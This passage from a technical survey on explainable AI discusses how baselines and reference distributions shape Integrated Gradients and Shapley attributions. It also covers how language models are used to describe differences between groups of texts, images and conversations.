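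These baselines were tested on pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans in which the diseased region was marked. The table shows the share of attribution that fell outside the marked region, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
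| One random healthy image | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion model) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual (autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

Counterfactual baselines generally did best, though a blurred copy was about as good for X-rays. Even with counterfactuals, more than half of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

This measure partly favours counterfactuals by design. A good counterfactual changes only the diseased region, so *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is close to 0 everywhere else. To check whether this alone explains the result, Geiger and colleagues used the plain difference between the scan and its counterfactual as the explanation. Between 87% and 97% of that difference lay outside the marked region, so the network's gradients add information.

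A more serious concern is that the measure assumes the network uses the same parts of the image as a doctor would. Suppose a network recognised sick patients by a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. If the counterfactual did not change the label, the label would get no attribution, the score would improve, and the explanation would hide the network's reliance on the label. Geiger and colleagues found some evidence that the assumption may fail. They took attributions from the baseline of zeros, deleted those outside the marked region, and ran the usual test of removing the highest-ranked pixels. The output did not fall quickly on any of the three datasets. Either the networks also use information from outside the region, or removing pixels disturbs them in other ways.

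*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) takes baselines from the opposite class when explaining how a network classifies tissue slides. The network divides each slide into small patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. For a slide with a tumour, the method samples patches from 30 slides without one. It does this because a list of zeros may have an unintended meaning, the dataset average leans towards the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide.

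Their method also changes the quantity it attributes from the output for one class to the squared distance between the network's logits for the slide and for the baseline. To test it, they filled a slide with patches from the opposite class and then put back the slide's own patches, highest attribution first. A higher score means that the network reached the right answer sooner. On breast cancer slides, the new method scored 0.950 with one classifier, compared with 0.891 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.893 for the plain gradient. With a simpler classifier, all three scored between 0.961 and 0.965.

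Every method that needed a baseline used the opposite class, so these figures can't show whether it is better than other baselines. If anything, they are a reason to doubt it, since Integrated Gradients with this baseline did no better than the plain gradient, which uses none. "Opposite" is also clear only when there are two classes. Another of the paper's datasets has three kinds of kidney cancer, so the baseline for one kind must come from another kind or a mixture of the other two. A mixture has the same problem as a pooled comparison group, because the result depends on what is in it.

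### A neutral baseline or a choice of question

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats the baseline as part of the question, whereas the search for a neutral baseline assumes that there is one best way to represent absence. The paper describes a climate study by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network estimated the average global temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the attributions explained why the estimate was 15.4°C instead of 0°C and covered the tropics and subtropics broadly. With the 1850–1880 average as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period and emphasised land and mid-latitude oceans. With a projection for 2025 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and all of them were small.

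None of these baselines is more correct than the others. Someone interested in global warming needs the second, although its temperature is neither zero nor neutral. A neutral baseline also corresponds to a question, roughly "Why this class instead of no preference?" That question makes sense for a classifier but has no obvious equivalent when a model predicts a temperature.

Higgs and colleagues also compared families of methods. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that serve as a simple model of chaotic weather. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate what each kind of method should find without using the network. At 500 points, most attribution methods closely matched the reference for their own family, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 in the size of the scores, but their correlations with a reference for a different kind of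 question were only 0.19 to 0.33. Plain gradients and gradient times input were almost uncorrelated when the signs of the scores were included. These methods evidently measure different things, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean that one is wrong. The experiment used only one explicit baseline, the average state, so the evidence about baselines comes from the climate study.

The evidence better supports the view that each baseline corresponds to a different question. Neutrality alone doesn't determine the attributions, and no baseline has performed best across images, tables and medical scans. But not every baseline is reasonable. The warning about the imperceptibly altered picture of a microscope still applies, because few people want a picture of an elephant explained by comparison with it. An analyst who wants an attribution relative to "nothing" also has to define "nothing" for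 that kind of data.

### How far the likeness to comparison groups goes

A baseline and a comparison group both determine what an explanation contrasts its subject with. Either can be implicit, like the zero baseline in gradient times input or the general population in a table of standardised averages. A counterfactual scan used as a baseline resembles a matched comparison group, because it differs from the patient's scan mainly in the disease, whereas a random healthy scan also differs in anatomy. In tests by Geiger and colleagues, the random healthy scan left more attribution outside the diseased region than the counterfactual scan did on all three datasets.

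The main difference is that a new baseline leaves the explained model unchanged, while a new comparison group requires a new inspector. For example, the regression of group A of the film reviews against group C has weights of 2.77 for "great" and −3.35 for "bad". Suppose we want to explain its log-odds for a review that contains "film" and "great" but not "bad".

| Regression | Baseline | "film" | "great" | "bad" |
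|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | a review with none of the three words | 0 | 2.77 | 0 |
| A against C | a review with "film" and "bad" | 0 | 2.77 | 3.35 |
| A against B | a review with none of the three words | 0 | 2.23 | 0 |
| A against B | a review with "film" and "bad" | 0 | 2.23 | 0 |

When the baseline is an empty review, the absence of "bad" can't receive any credit, just as black pixels can't when the baseline is a black image. Changing the baseline to a review that contains "bad" reveals this part of the regression. But when group B replaces group C, the weight of "bad" becomes 0, so the word receives no credit under any baseline. The comparison group determines what the inspector learns to use, and the baseline can only select among those features.

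For the same reason, differences between two attributions are easier to explain than differences between two contrastive descriptions. If only the baseline has changed, that change accounts for the whole difference, apart from errors in approximating the integral. Two inspectors may also differ because of the L1 penalty, the sample of inputs or the proportion of comparison inputs.

Integrated Gradients always gives 0 to a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline. But a logistic regression can give a large weight to a feature that has the same average in both groups, as it did for length in the two groups of reviews.

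A baseline can also lie outside the data, where the model had no training examples and its gradients may be uninformative. For example, in its normal course the Lorenz-63 system never reaches the state where all three variables are zero. Using a real input as the baseline doesn't remove the problem, because the line between two real photographs passes through blends of the two. A contrastive inspector that compares only real inputs avoids both this problem and impossible households.

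Gradients may be unreliable even for inputs within the range of the data. The Lorenz-63 network's forecasts were almost perfect, but its explanations were furthest from the physical references in the stable regions, where its forecasts were best. Small errors don't grow in those regions, so a network can predict well there even if its sensitivities are wrong.

An attribution explains an output, so it may not show why two inputs belong to different groups. Groups A and B are both positive, so the network might give a review from each the same score. Using one review as the baseline for the other would then produce attributions that add up to zero, like the −1.5 and 1.5 for the baseline (2, 1). These would show which differences offset each other in the score, but not which put the reviews in separate groups. To explain the grouping by attribution, an analyst needs an output that measures group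 membership, such as the log-odds of a regression that separates A from B. The analyst therefore has to choose a comparison group before choosing a baseline.

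## Comparing with a group of reference inputs instead of one

Pixels that match the baseline get no attribution, so a black baseline gives none to black pixels. An analyst can average the attributions from many baselines to avoid depending on a single one. These baselines form a reference distribution, a set of inputs in which some may have more weight than others.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, apply this idea to Integrated Gradients. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives feature *i* the attribution

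EGᵢ(*x*) = average of IGᵢ(*x*, *x*′) over references *x*′ drawn from the data

Computing a full integral for every reference would be slow, so Expected Gradients uses random samples that each need only one gradient. For each sample, it draws a random reference and a random point on the line from that reference to the input, then multiplies the gradient at that point by *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. It averages the results over many samples.

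With a group of references, the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the average output for the references. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that when the first run's input is the only reference, the attributions explain why the forecast changed between the two runs, whereas with many references they explain the gap between the second forecast and the average forecast for the references.

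Averaged attributions still depend on which baselines are used. For *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the input (1, 2), the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) gave *x*₁ attributions of 1, 0 and 2. The average attribution is 1 for both *x*₁ and *x*₂. Adding the fourth baseline from that example, (2, 1), changes the averages to 0.375 for *x*₁ and 1.125 for *x*₂.

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients on 18 measures of attribution quality, using artificial data with correlated features. Expected Gradients scored better on 17, but usually by a small margin, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The measures removed features by replacing them with averages, estimates or values from other inputs, which resembles the way Expected Gradients represents a missing feature.

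### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In attribution, the features are the players. The method starts from a reference input and switches its features, one at a time, to the values of the input being explained. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it switches. The credit depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients is a related method, which *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) traces to the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule for sharing costs in economics.

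*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) uses the example of a removal company whose model recommends hiring an applicant (output 1) only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. The model recommends a man who lifts well, and the reference is a woman who doesn't. If her features are switched to his one at a time, the output changes from 0 to 1 only at the second switch, so the feature switched second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two possible orders gives sex and lifting Shapley values of 0.5 each.

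With a reference distribution, the analyst repeats this for every reference and takes the average. In the example, there are three kinds of applicant.

| Reference | Share of applicants | Credit for sex | Credit for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman, poor lifter | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| man, poor lifter | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| man, good lifter | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Lifting gets nine times as much credit as sex, although the two conditions play the same role in the model. Merrick and Taly find this counter-intuitive, but it is reasonable if the question is what sets this man apart from the other applicants, since nine in ten of them are also men. If all four combinations of sex and lifting counted equally, each feature would get 0.375, but a quarter of the references would then be women who lift well, and the data contain none.

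The original definition of SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, instead fills in missing features using only references that match the input on the features already switched. Merrick and Taly show the effect with a second model, which hires every man and ignores lifting. All the good lifters in the data are men, so learning that an applicant lifts well raises the expected output from 0.9 to 1. Lifting therefore gets half the credit, 0.05 out of 0.10, which hides the model's complete reliance on sex. Filling in the missing features without regard to those already switched gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0.

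### Choosing references to ask a question

Merrick and Taly prove that, apart from this matching version, Shapley values for a reference distribution are the average of the values for its individual references. They conclude that the person who wants the explanation should choose the references to ask a specific contrastive question, rather than leave the choice to the software. If a grading program gives an essay a B+, the student probably wants to know why it didn't get an A−, so the references should be the essays that got an A−, not all the essays.

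One test of this used a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model gave one applicant with a high income a score of 0.28, which was too high to qualify for a loan. The average score was 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for accepted ones.

| Feature | Compared with all applications | Compared with accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
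| address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

An applicant who saw only the comparison with all applications would conclude that credit score, income and debt played no part in the rejection. Most of those applications were also rejected. When the comparison is with successful applications only, the three features account for almost a third of the gap.

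Merrick and Taly also advise analysts to look at the spread of the attributions as well as the mean. Suppose a model returns its only feature unchanged, so that *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the input is 5. With a reference of 0 the attribution is +5, and with a reference of 10 it is −5. The mean of these two attributions is 0, which suggests that the model ignores the feature.

A model of hourly bicycle rentals gave a similar result. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of day had a mean attribution of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. But the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value for more than 60% of the individual references. Some references came from busier times of day and others from quieter ones, so the hour's positive and negative attributions largely cancelled in the mean.

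Merrick and Taly keep such differences visible by clustering the references according to the attributions they produce. The next table shows the result for a well-educated person whose chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, as predicted by a model, was surprisingly low.

| References | Share | Average prediction | Education | Marital status | Capital gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
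| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.70 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | −0.14 | 0.01 |

Education raises this person's prediction relative to cluster 4 and lowers it a great deal relative to cluster 5, although it seems irrelevant on average. Because the clusters are groups of inputs, a reader also needs a description of who is in them, and the attributions supply only part of that.

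A small sample of references adds random error. With 100 references, the estimated mean for the hour of day was −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. That width implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals between references. Using the whole test set narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1. A narrow interval shows only that the mean is precise, and the values for individual references may still vary as much as before.

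In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and input fixed and repeatedly drew new sets of 100 references, a number SHAP's tutorials often use. For one loan application that a network rejected with high confidence, two runs gave lists of the three most important features with none in common. The new references may not be the only cause, because the software also picks combinations of features at random. Replacing the references with a few k-means cluster centres made the results steadier, but they could then differ sharply from those for the full data. Hwang and colleagues explain that a summarised set of references defines a different quantity, so the steadier results may not estimate the quantity originally intended.

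### An average that matches no real input

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object to using the average output as the foil. People usually ask for an explanation because they expected a different outcome. But the model may not produce the average output for any input, so nobody who understands the situation would have expected it. For example, if a model gives half of all applicants a score near 0 and the other half a score near 1, the average is about 0.5, which no applicant gets.

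One reply is to compare the input with each reference separately, as Merrick and Taly do. Kumar and colleagues accept that this changes the question to "Why *f*(*x*) rather than *f*(*r*)?", where *r* is one of the references. If *r* is a real input, *f*(*r*) is a real outcome. But they doubt that averaging the answers for many references gives a sensible summary, since people find some contrasts far more meaningful than others.

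Using real inputs as references also leaves the intermediate steps unrealistic, as with the impossible households. For example, if a model's third feature is always the product of the first two, switching one feature at a time breaks that rule. SHAP's original definition avoids this by using matching references, but it may assign importance to features the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues see serious problems with both approaches.

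Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, replies that the two versions answer different questions. Someone auditing a model may want to know how it behaves even on impossible inputs, while someone using the model to learn about the world needs realistic ones. Watson also recommends drawing references from a "relevant subspace", which consists of real cases that have the outcome the person has in mind and meet any other conditions they care about.

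Watson applied this to COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, by training a random forest to imitate its scores. Watson compared the defendants with the highest scores to 356 reference defendants who were at most 33 years old and had at least one prior offence, but whose predicted risk was in the lower half. The gap between Black and white defendants in the attribution for race was larger with these references than with the whole dataset. In a linear model, changing the references would shift every defendant's attribution for race by the same amount, so the gap would stay the same. If both comparisons covered the same defendants, the forest's use of race must depend on other features, such as age or prior offences.

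In another example, two invented patients have identical measurements and the same high predicted risk from diabetes, but one would rather give up fat and the other carbohydrates. Watson chose different references for each. In the first patient's explanation, body mass index got 95 points and blood pressure got 29. In the second's, they got 43 and 67. Both explanations are correct for their references, but a patient who doesn't know the references could easily take the explanation as a neutral account of the risk.

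Kumar and colleagues also warn against reading attributions as advice. In their example, a model outputs 2 − (*x* − 1)², and the inputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 0. A person with *x* = 1 has an output of 2, so the feature's attribution is +2. That person may think that a higher *x* would raise the output further, but 2 is already the maximum.

### From pairs of inputs to pairs of groups

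So far, only one side of the comparison has been a group. To describe a whole group *G* by contrast with a comparison group *H*, an analyst can explain every member of *G* with every member of *H* as the baseline, and average the results. In a linear model with weights *w*ᵢ, the attribution for one pair is *w*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ). If *G* has *n* members and *H* has *m*, the average over all pairs is

(1/*nm*) × sum over all pairs of *w*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) = *w*ᵢ × (mean of feature *i* in *G* − mean of feature *i* in *H*)

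The sum simplifies because each member of *G* appears in *m* pairs and each member of *H* in *n* pairs. So each feature's attribution is the model's weight for that feature times the difference between its means in the two groups. The attributions add up to the difference between the groups' average outputs.

This combines a feature's weight and its difference in means, which earlier had to be reported side by side. A feature gets an attribution only if both are nonzero. In the example of praise and length, the weights are 4 and −4 and the differences are 1 and 0, so praise gets 4 and length, the suppressor variable, gets 0. For group A of the film reviews against the negative reviews in group C, "bad" gets 1.84, "great" 1.66 and "film" 0.

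However, the attributions to length cancel out only on average. In a single pair, one review is usually longer than the other, so length typically has an attribution of several points, positive or negative. Reporting the spread of these attributions would show that the classifier does use length.

In a nonlinear model, averaging attributions over pairs can reveal differences that the means don't show. Suppose each review in a group contains both "funny" and "sad" or neither, while each review in the comparison group contains exactly one of them. The model 1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂ returns 1 for the first group and 0 for the comparison group. Any pair differs in one word, which gets the full attribution of 1, so each word gets 0.5 when averaged over all pairs. Comparing the groups' average members would give 0 for both words, because the averages are identical. The pairwise result shows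 that both words matter, but it doesn't reveal the rule "both or neither".

Two groups of a thousand inputs each form a million pairs. The analyst can estimate the average over all of them from a random sample of pairs, just as Expected Gradients samples random references.

Plumb and colleagues tried the pairwise average on the artificial data they used to test Transitive Global Translations. They first trained a classifier to predict a point's group from its compressed representation, which gave them an output measuring group membership. The average correctly found the two features that produce the groups and ignored the noise, but it also kept *x*₄, the near-copy of *x*₁ that their own method left out. They fairly take this as a sign that the average is worse at finding short descriptions, but keeping *x*₄ isn't a mistake, since the model evidently responds to it.

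The inconsistency between pairs of groups, described earlier, arose partly because both the reference and the output being explained changed. To explain the difference from A to B, Plumb and colleagues used the classifier's output for B, and to explain the difference from B to A, they used its output for A. In a linear model, these outputs have different weights, so the two descriptions needn't be opposites. Averaging over the outputs for all groups gave every feature an attribution of 0. This must happen if the outputs are probabilities, because they always add up to 1, so their average never changes.

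### Separate baselines for two demographic groups

Lenders may want to check whether a model uses the same reasons for applicants from different demographic groups. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) shows that explaining each applicant relative to the average of their own group can make a model that treats everyone alike appear to discriminate.

In their example, an applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and a similar applicant earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. If the model gives income the same weight for both, the applicants' income attributions are proportional to 10 and 7. Income seems to help the first applicant more, although that applicant earns less.

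Let *x* and *x̃* be the two applicants' values for a feature, *b* and *b̃* their groups' averages, and *g* the gradient, which Popoola and Sheppard assume is nearly constant. The difference between the attributions is

(*x* − *b*)*g* − (*x̃* − *b̃*)*g* = (*x* − *x̃*)*g* + (*b̃* − *b*)*g*

In the example, the difference of 3 consists of −2 from the applicants' own incomes and +5 from the group averages. The +5 reflects how the groups differ, not how the model treats them.

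They fix this by using one baseline for both applicants, the average of those who share the first applicant's group and true outcome. The incomes then get 10 and 12. The baseline cancels, leaving only the −2 from the applicants' incomes.

Using a separate baseline for each group can also hide differences between groups. In a linear model, attributions relative to a group's own mean average to zero across its members, however much the groups differ. That mean is a sensible baseline for explaining why one member stands out from the rest of its group, but the resulting attributions aren't comparable across groups.

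Popoola and Sheppard use the shared baseline in a score for inconsistent reasoning. They match each applicant with a real applicant from the other group who has the same outcome and similar finances. They scale the two applicants' attribution vectors to the same length and measure the distance between them, from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for opposite ones. On German credit data, an ordinary network and five methods for making predictions fairer scored between 0.54 and 0.56, while a network trained to keep the score low scored 0.21.

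The choice of baseline affects this score because of the scaling, even though the baseline cancels in the derivation. Suppose a model adds up income and savings, in thousands of dollars, and we compare two applicants with (60, 30) and (62, 30). With a baseline of (50, 20), their attributions are (10, 10) and (12, 10), and the score is 0.05. With a baseline of (59, 29), their attributions are (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the score rises to 0.23, although the model applies the same formula to both applicants. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that even a fair model can have a nonzero score because of differences between matched applicants. On artificial data whose outcomes depended only on financial features unrelated to the group, an ordinary network scored 0.29. A high score may therefore justify investigating a model, but it doesn't prove discrimination.

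### When the baseline changes the groups

In all these cases, the groups existed before anyone chose a baseline. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) instead forms groups from the attributions. Its method, GAM, converts each input's attributions to shares of the total, ignoring their signs, and clusters inputs in which the same features have similar ranks and shares. It then explains each cluster with the attributions of its most central member.

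They tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A predicted the class for half of the inputs, and only B did for the other half. They first computed attributions with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for random variations of an input and needs no baseline. GAM split the 2,000 test inputs into clusters of 953 and 1,047, close to the correct halves.

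With Integrated Gradients, the cluster sizes depended heavily on the baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues searched for a baseline with a neutral prediction and got clusters of 610 and 1,390, so nearly 400 inputs must have been in the wrong cluster. With DeepLIFT, both the cluster sizes and the importance of the features varied greatly with the baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues report that there is no natural baseline for these data.

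The layout of the data may explain this. Both features lie between 0 and 2 for one half of the inputs and between 3 and 5 for the other. A single baseline can't be close to both halves, so the line from it to a distant input may cross a region where the other feature matters, and that feature then gets some of the attribution.

The effect isn't always so large. For 1,000 mushrooms that a network classified as poisonous or not, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the top features varied only slightly with the baseline. But when changing the baseline changes the groups themselves, a better inspector can't correct the problem, because it would accurately describe groups that another baseline would not have produced.

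## Describing groups in words with language models

Averages, weights and tree questions can only use features that the analyst has already measured. A language model can read the inputs and describe them with concepts that the analyst hasn't measured, such as sarcasm or a formal tone. To use one as an inspector, the analyst writes a prompt that contains evidence about the group and asks for a description. The evidence may be a sample of the inputs, a short summary of each input, or statistics computed from all of them. For a contrastive description, the prompt also includes outsiders, which are inputs from a comparison group.

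Suppose a prompt contains 20 film reviews from group A and asks what they have in common. A model might answer "positive film reviews", which is true but fits group B equally well. If the prompt also contains 20 reviews from B and asks how A differs, the model has to find something else, such as stronger praise. If the comparison reviews come instead from group C, whose reviews are negative, "positive" is enough to distinguish A.

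A model that is shown only the members of a group still makes an implicit comparison when it describes them. The members share many properties, and the model has to select which to mention. It probably relies on what is usual in its training text, which is a comparison group that the analyst didn't choose and can't inspect.

### Proposing a difference and then testing it

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) divides the work between two models. The proposer, GPT-3, receives five texts from each of two sets and completes the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". The number of texts is small because GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once.

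Five random texts may not show the difference, because the two sets usually overlap. The researchers therefore train a classifier to tell the sets apart and draw some of the samples only from the texts it classifies with the highest confidence. They use 30 samples and generate two descriptions from each, which gives 60 proposals.

The verifier, a question-answering model, then tests each proposal on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each set. For the proposal "is more positive", it answers whether the group's text is more positive than the comparison text, then answers again with the texts swapped. The proposal scores 1 for the pair if the answers are yes and then no, 0 if they are no and then yes, and 0.5 if both answers are the same. The average over all pairs is an AUC in which ties count as half.

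Some proposals are simply true or false of each text. If such a proposal is true of a share *p* of the group and a share *q* of the comparison group, a perfect verifier gives it

score = 1/2 + (*p* − *q*)/2

For group A, "contains 'great'" scores 0.80 against C and 0.75 against B, while "is about a film" scores 0.5 against either. The verifier again uses the difference in averages, but applies it to a statement instead of a word count. A description that fits both sets equally well therefore scores no better than chance, however fluent it is.

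Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 pairs of text sets whose difference people had already described, and rated the systems' descriptions without knowing which system had produced each one. The table shows how often at least one of a system's five descriptions matched or came close to a human one.

| Proposer | Verifier | Matched or came close |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | no | 7% |
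| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | yes | 31% |
| The same, with extra training on the task | yes | 61% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, with extra training | yes | 76% |

Even after the extra training, the proposer sometimes wrote descriptions that were unrelated or focused on one text in its sample. The verifier helps remove these because a detail from one text will rarely hold across 400 pairs.

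Some of the descriptions were better than the human ones. One dataset had served for years as a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "objective" sentences as plot summaries and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews, which is how the dataset's creators had collected them. In a collection of spam messages, it reported that spam contains more hyperlinks. The researchers then gave ten of their own work messages with links to a classifier trained on that collection. The classifier labelled all ten as spam, but labelled none as spam after the links were removed.

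The system can also label clusters by comparing each one with all the others. For each of ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences, one of the researchers read 20 sentences and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's five. When crowd workers judged the descriptions, the system's scored 0.80 on average and the researcher's scored 0.77. The system had an advantage, though, because the researcher wrote only one description per cluster.

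Scores like these depend on how the judge interprets the description. Zhong and colleagues point out that people from different social backgrounds disagree about which sentences are "offensive". A description in words may therefore select different inputs depending on the judge, whereas a threshold in a decision tree always selects the same ones.

### Telling the model what the analyst wants to know

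A difference that passes the test can still be useless. Suppose an analyst compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to find out how their styles differ. The description "achieves higher scores" separates the two sets perfectly, but the analyst already knew that. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore add the purpose of the comparison to the prompt.

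They tested this on 300 pairs of artificial text sets, each with two differences. For example, one set might contain English texts mostly about sports and the other French texts mostly about art, with the system prompted to describe only the difference in topic. The sets differ completely in language, but the topic fits only 60% to 100% of the texts. The table shows how often the system's single answer was the requested difference.

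| Proposer | Neither goal nor test | Goal only | Test only | Goal and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, a later version of GPT-3 | 1% | 4% | 2% | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 8% | 15% | 27% |

Testing the proposals isn't enough, because "is in English" scores higher on the test than the correct answer. Including the goal in the prompt steers the proposer away from that description. On 100 more realistic problems, the researchers rated 79% of the proposals as relevant when the prompt included the goal and 52% when it didn't.

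The revised system scores a description by the share of texts it fits in one set (*p*) minus the share it fits in the other (*q*). A language model does the scoring. Crowd workers rescored 21 selected descriptions, and 13 of these showed a statistically significant difference. In all five cases that the researchers discuss in detail, the model's score was higher than the crowd workers'. For example, reviews of an airline's low-price subsidiary mentioned a lack of legroom more often than reviews of the airline itself. The difference was 0.38 in the model's scoring and 0.16 in the crowd workers'.

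One likely reason is that the model accepts a description as fitting more readily than people do. Another is that the model scored the descriptions on the half of the texts used to generate them, while the crowd workers judged them on the other half. The two sets of scores still had a rank correlation of 0.71, so the model's scores are more useful for ranking descriptions than for estimating how large a difference is.

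The system also gave redundant descriptions. For one set of reviews, it reported both "the rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and "the staff being rude and unhelpful". Like near-duplicate words on a list, such paraphrases can take the place of a different finding.

A description can also be true but too narrow. When people wrote about happy moments, women mentioned children or family more often than men. Zhong and colleagues note that women may mention people of all kinds more often. To find out, an analyst could test the broader description "mentions other people" on the same texts, or compare only the texts that mention other people.

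### The same procedure for images

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang et al., 2023) introduced VisDiff, which adapts the procedure to images. One model captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 proposes ten differences based on the captions. After three rounds with new samples, CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, compares every proposal with every image in both sets. VisDiff then ranks the proposals by AUC, which measures how well a proposal's match scores tell the two sets apart.

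Dunlap and colleagues built 150 pairs of image sets with a known difference, such as dogs and cats in a park (easy), SUVs and sedans (medium), or people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains (hard). GPT-4 scored the results against the known difference, giving half a point for partial matches.

| Pairs | Top description | Best of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.99 |
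| Medium | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hard | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Hard, without the ranker | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The ranker improved the results less than the verifier improved those of the untrained GPT-3, probably because GPT-4's proposals were better to begin with. The proposer's input also matters. GPT-4 given the images directly, arranged in one large grid, did better than VisDiff on easy pairs but slightly worse on hard ones, perhaps because small details were lost in the grid.

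On hard pairs, results improved until the prompt held about 20 captions per set and then got worse. This may be less of a problem for newer models, which handle long prompts better. The method also worked fairly well on mixed sets. When about 30% of the images were in the wrong set, the score for the top description fell only from 0.63 to 0.49.

VisDiff's descriptions don't show how much a difference matters. Dunlap and colleagues compared photographs that two image classifiers had misclassified with photographs that both had classified correctly. One of the top descriptions of the errors was "people interacting with objects". They checked this description by using a separate program to detect people in the images. One classifier was right for 67.2% of the images with people and 70.0% of those without, and the other for 68.8% and 72.3%. Both classifiers did worse on images with people, but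 a reader who saw only the description might expect a much larger difference.

*ImageSet2Text* (2025) builds a contrastive description from two self-descriptive ones. It first describes each image set separately, as a graph. The proposer then compares the two graphs instead of two samples of captions. In five of six cases, this gave better descriptions of the difference than VisDiff's captions did.

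This doesn't settle whether a prompt should include outsiders, because both proposers had information about both sets. The advantage may come from summarising a whole set instead of a small sample. Describing each set separately may also leave out something that is notable only when the sets are compared. For example, a description of group A of the reviews is unlikely to mention that the word "bad" is rare.

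### Naming many groups automatically

An analyst with thousands of groups can't read samples from each. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that the AI company Anthropic uses to study conversations with its assistant, Claude. The system is designed for privacy, so no employee has to read the conversations. A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the user's task. Clio converts the summaries into lists of numbers and clusters them with k-means. A model then reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a summary for it. Clio also arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad to narrow.

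The model must leave out anything that could identify a person or a small organisation. If a cluster's conversations all concern one small business, the label can't name the business, even if the name would describe the conversations well. Some labels will therefore be deliberately less specific than the groups they describe.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the general topic is preserved through all the steps, but weaker evidence about individual labels, because two clusters on different kinds of coding problem could have the same title and still be put in the correct category.

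Once the clusters have names, an analyst can compare groups by counting how often each cluster appears in them. Tamkin and colleagues compared how common each cluster was in different languages and found, for example, that conversations in Japanese discuss elder care more often than is typical. Because the labels stay the same when the comparison group changes, the results for different languages are easy to compare.

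*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) names groups of words on which two language models perform differently. For each word in a large collection of texts, the method combines 768 numbers that represent the word's meaning in context with the probability each model gave it. It gives the two probabilities extra weight because they would otherwise have little influence beside the 768 numbers. It then looks for features that many of these combinations share, and groups up to 50 words that show each feature most strongly. It keeps a group only if one model gave its words clearly higher probabilities than the other did.

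Claude 3.5 Sonnet then reads the words in context, decides whether they form a coherent group and writes a label. In a second round, it gets the label with examples and keeps it, replaces it or rejects the group. One label describes the word "were" in phrases like "if you were", and another describes exclamation marks after emotional statements. The method also revealed that larger models are better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. An average over all the texts would hide such differences, and two of the models had almost the same average performance.

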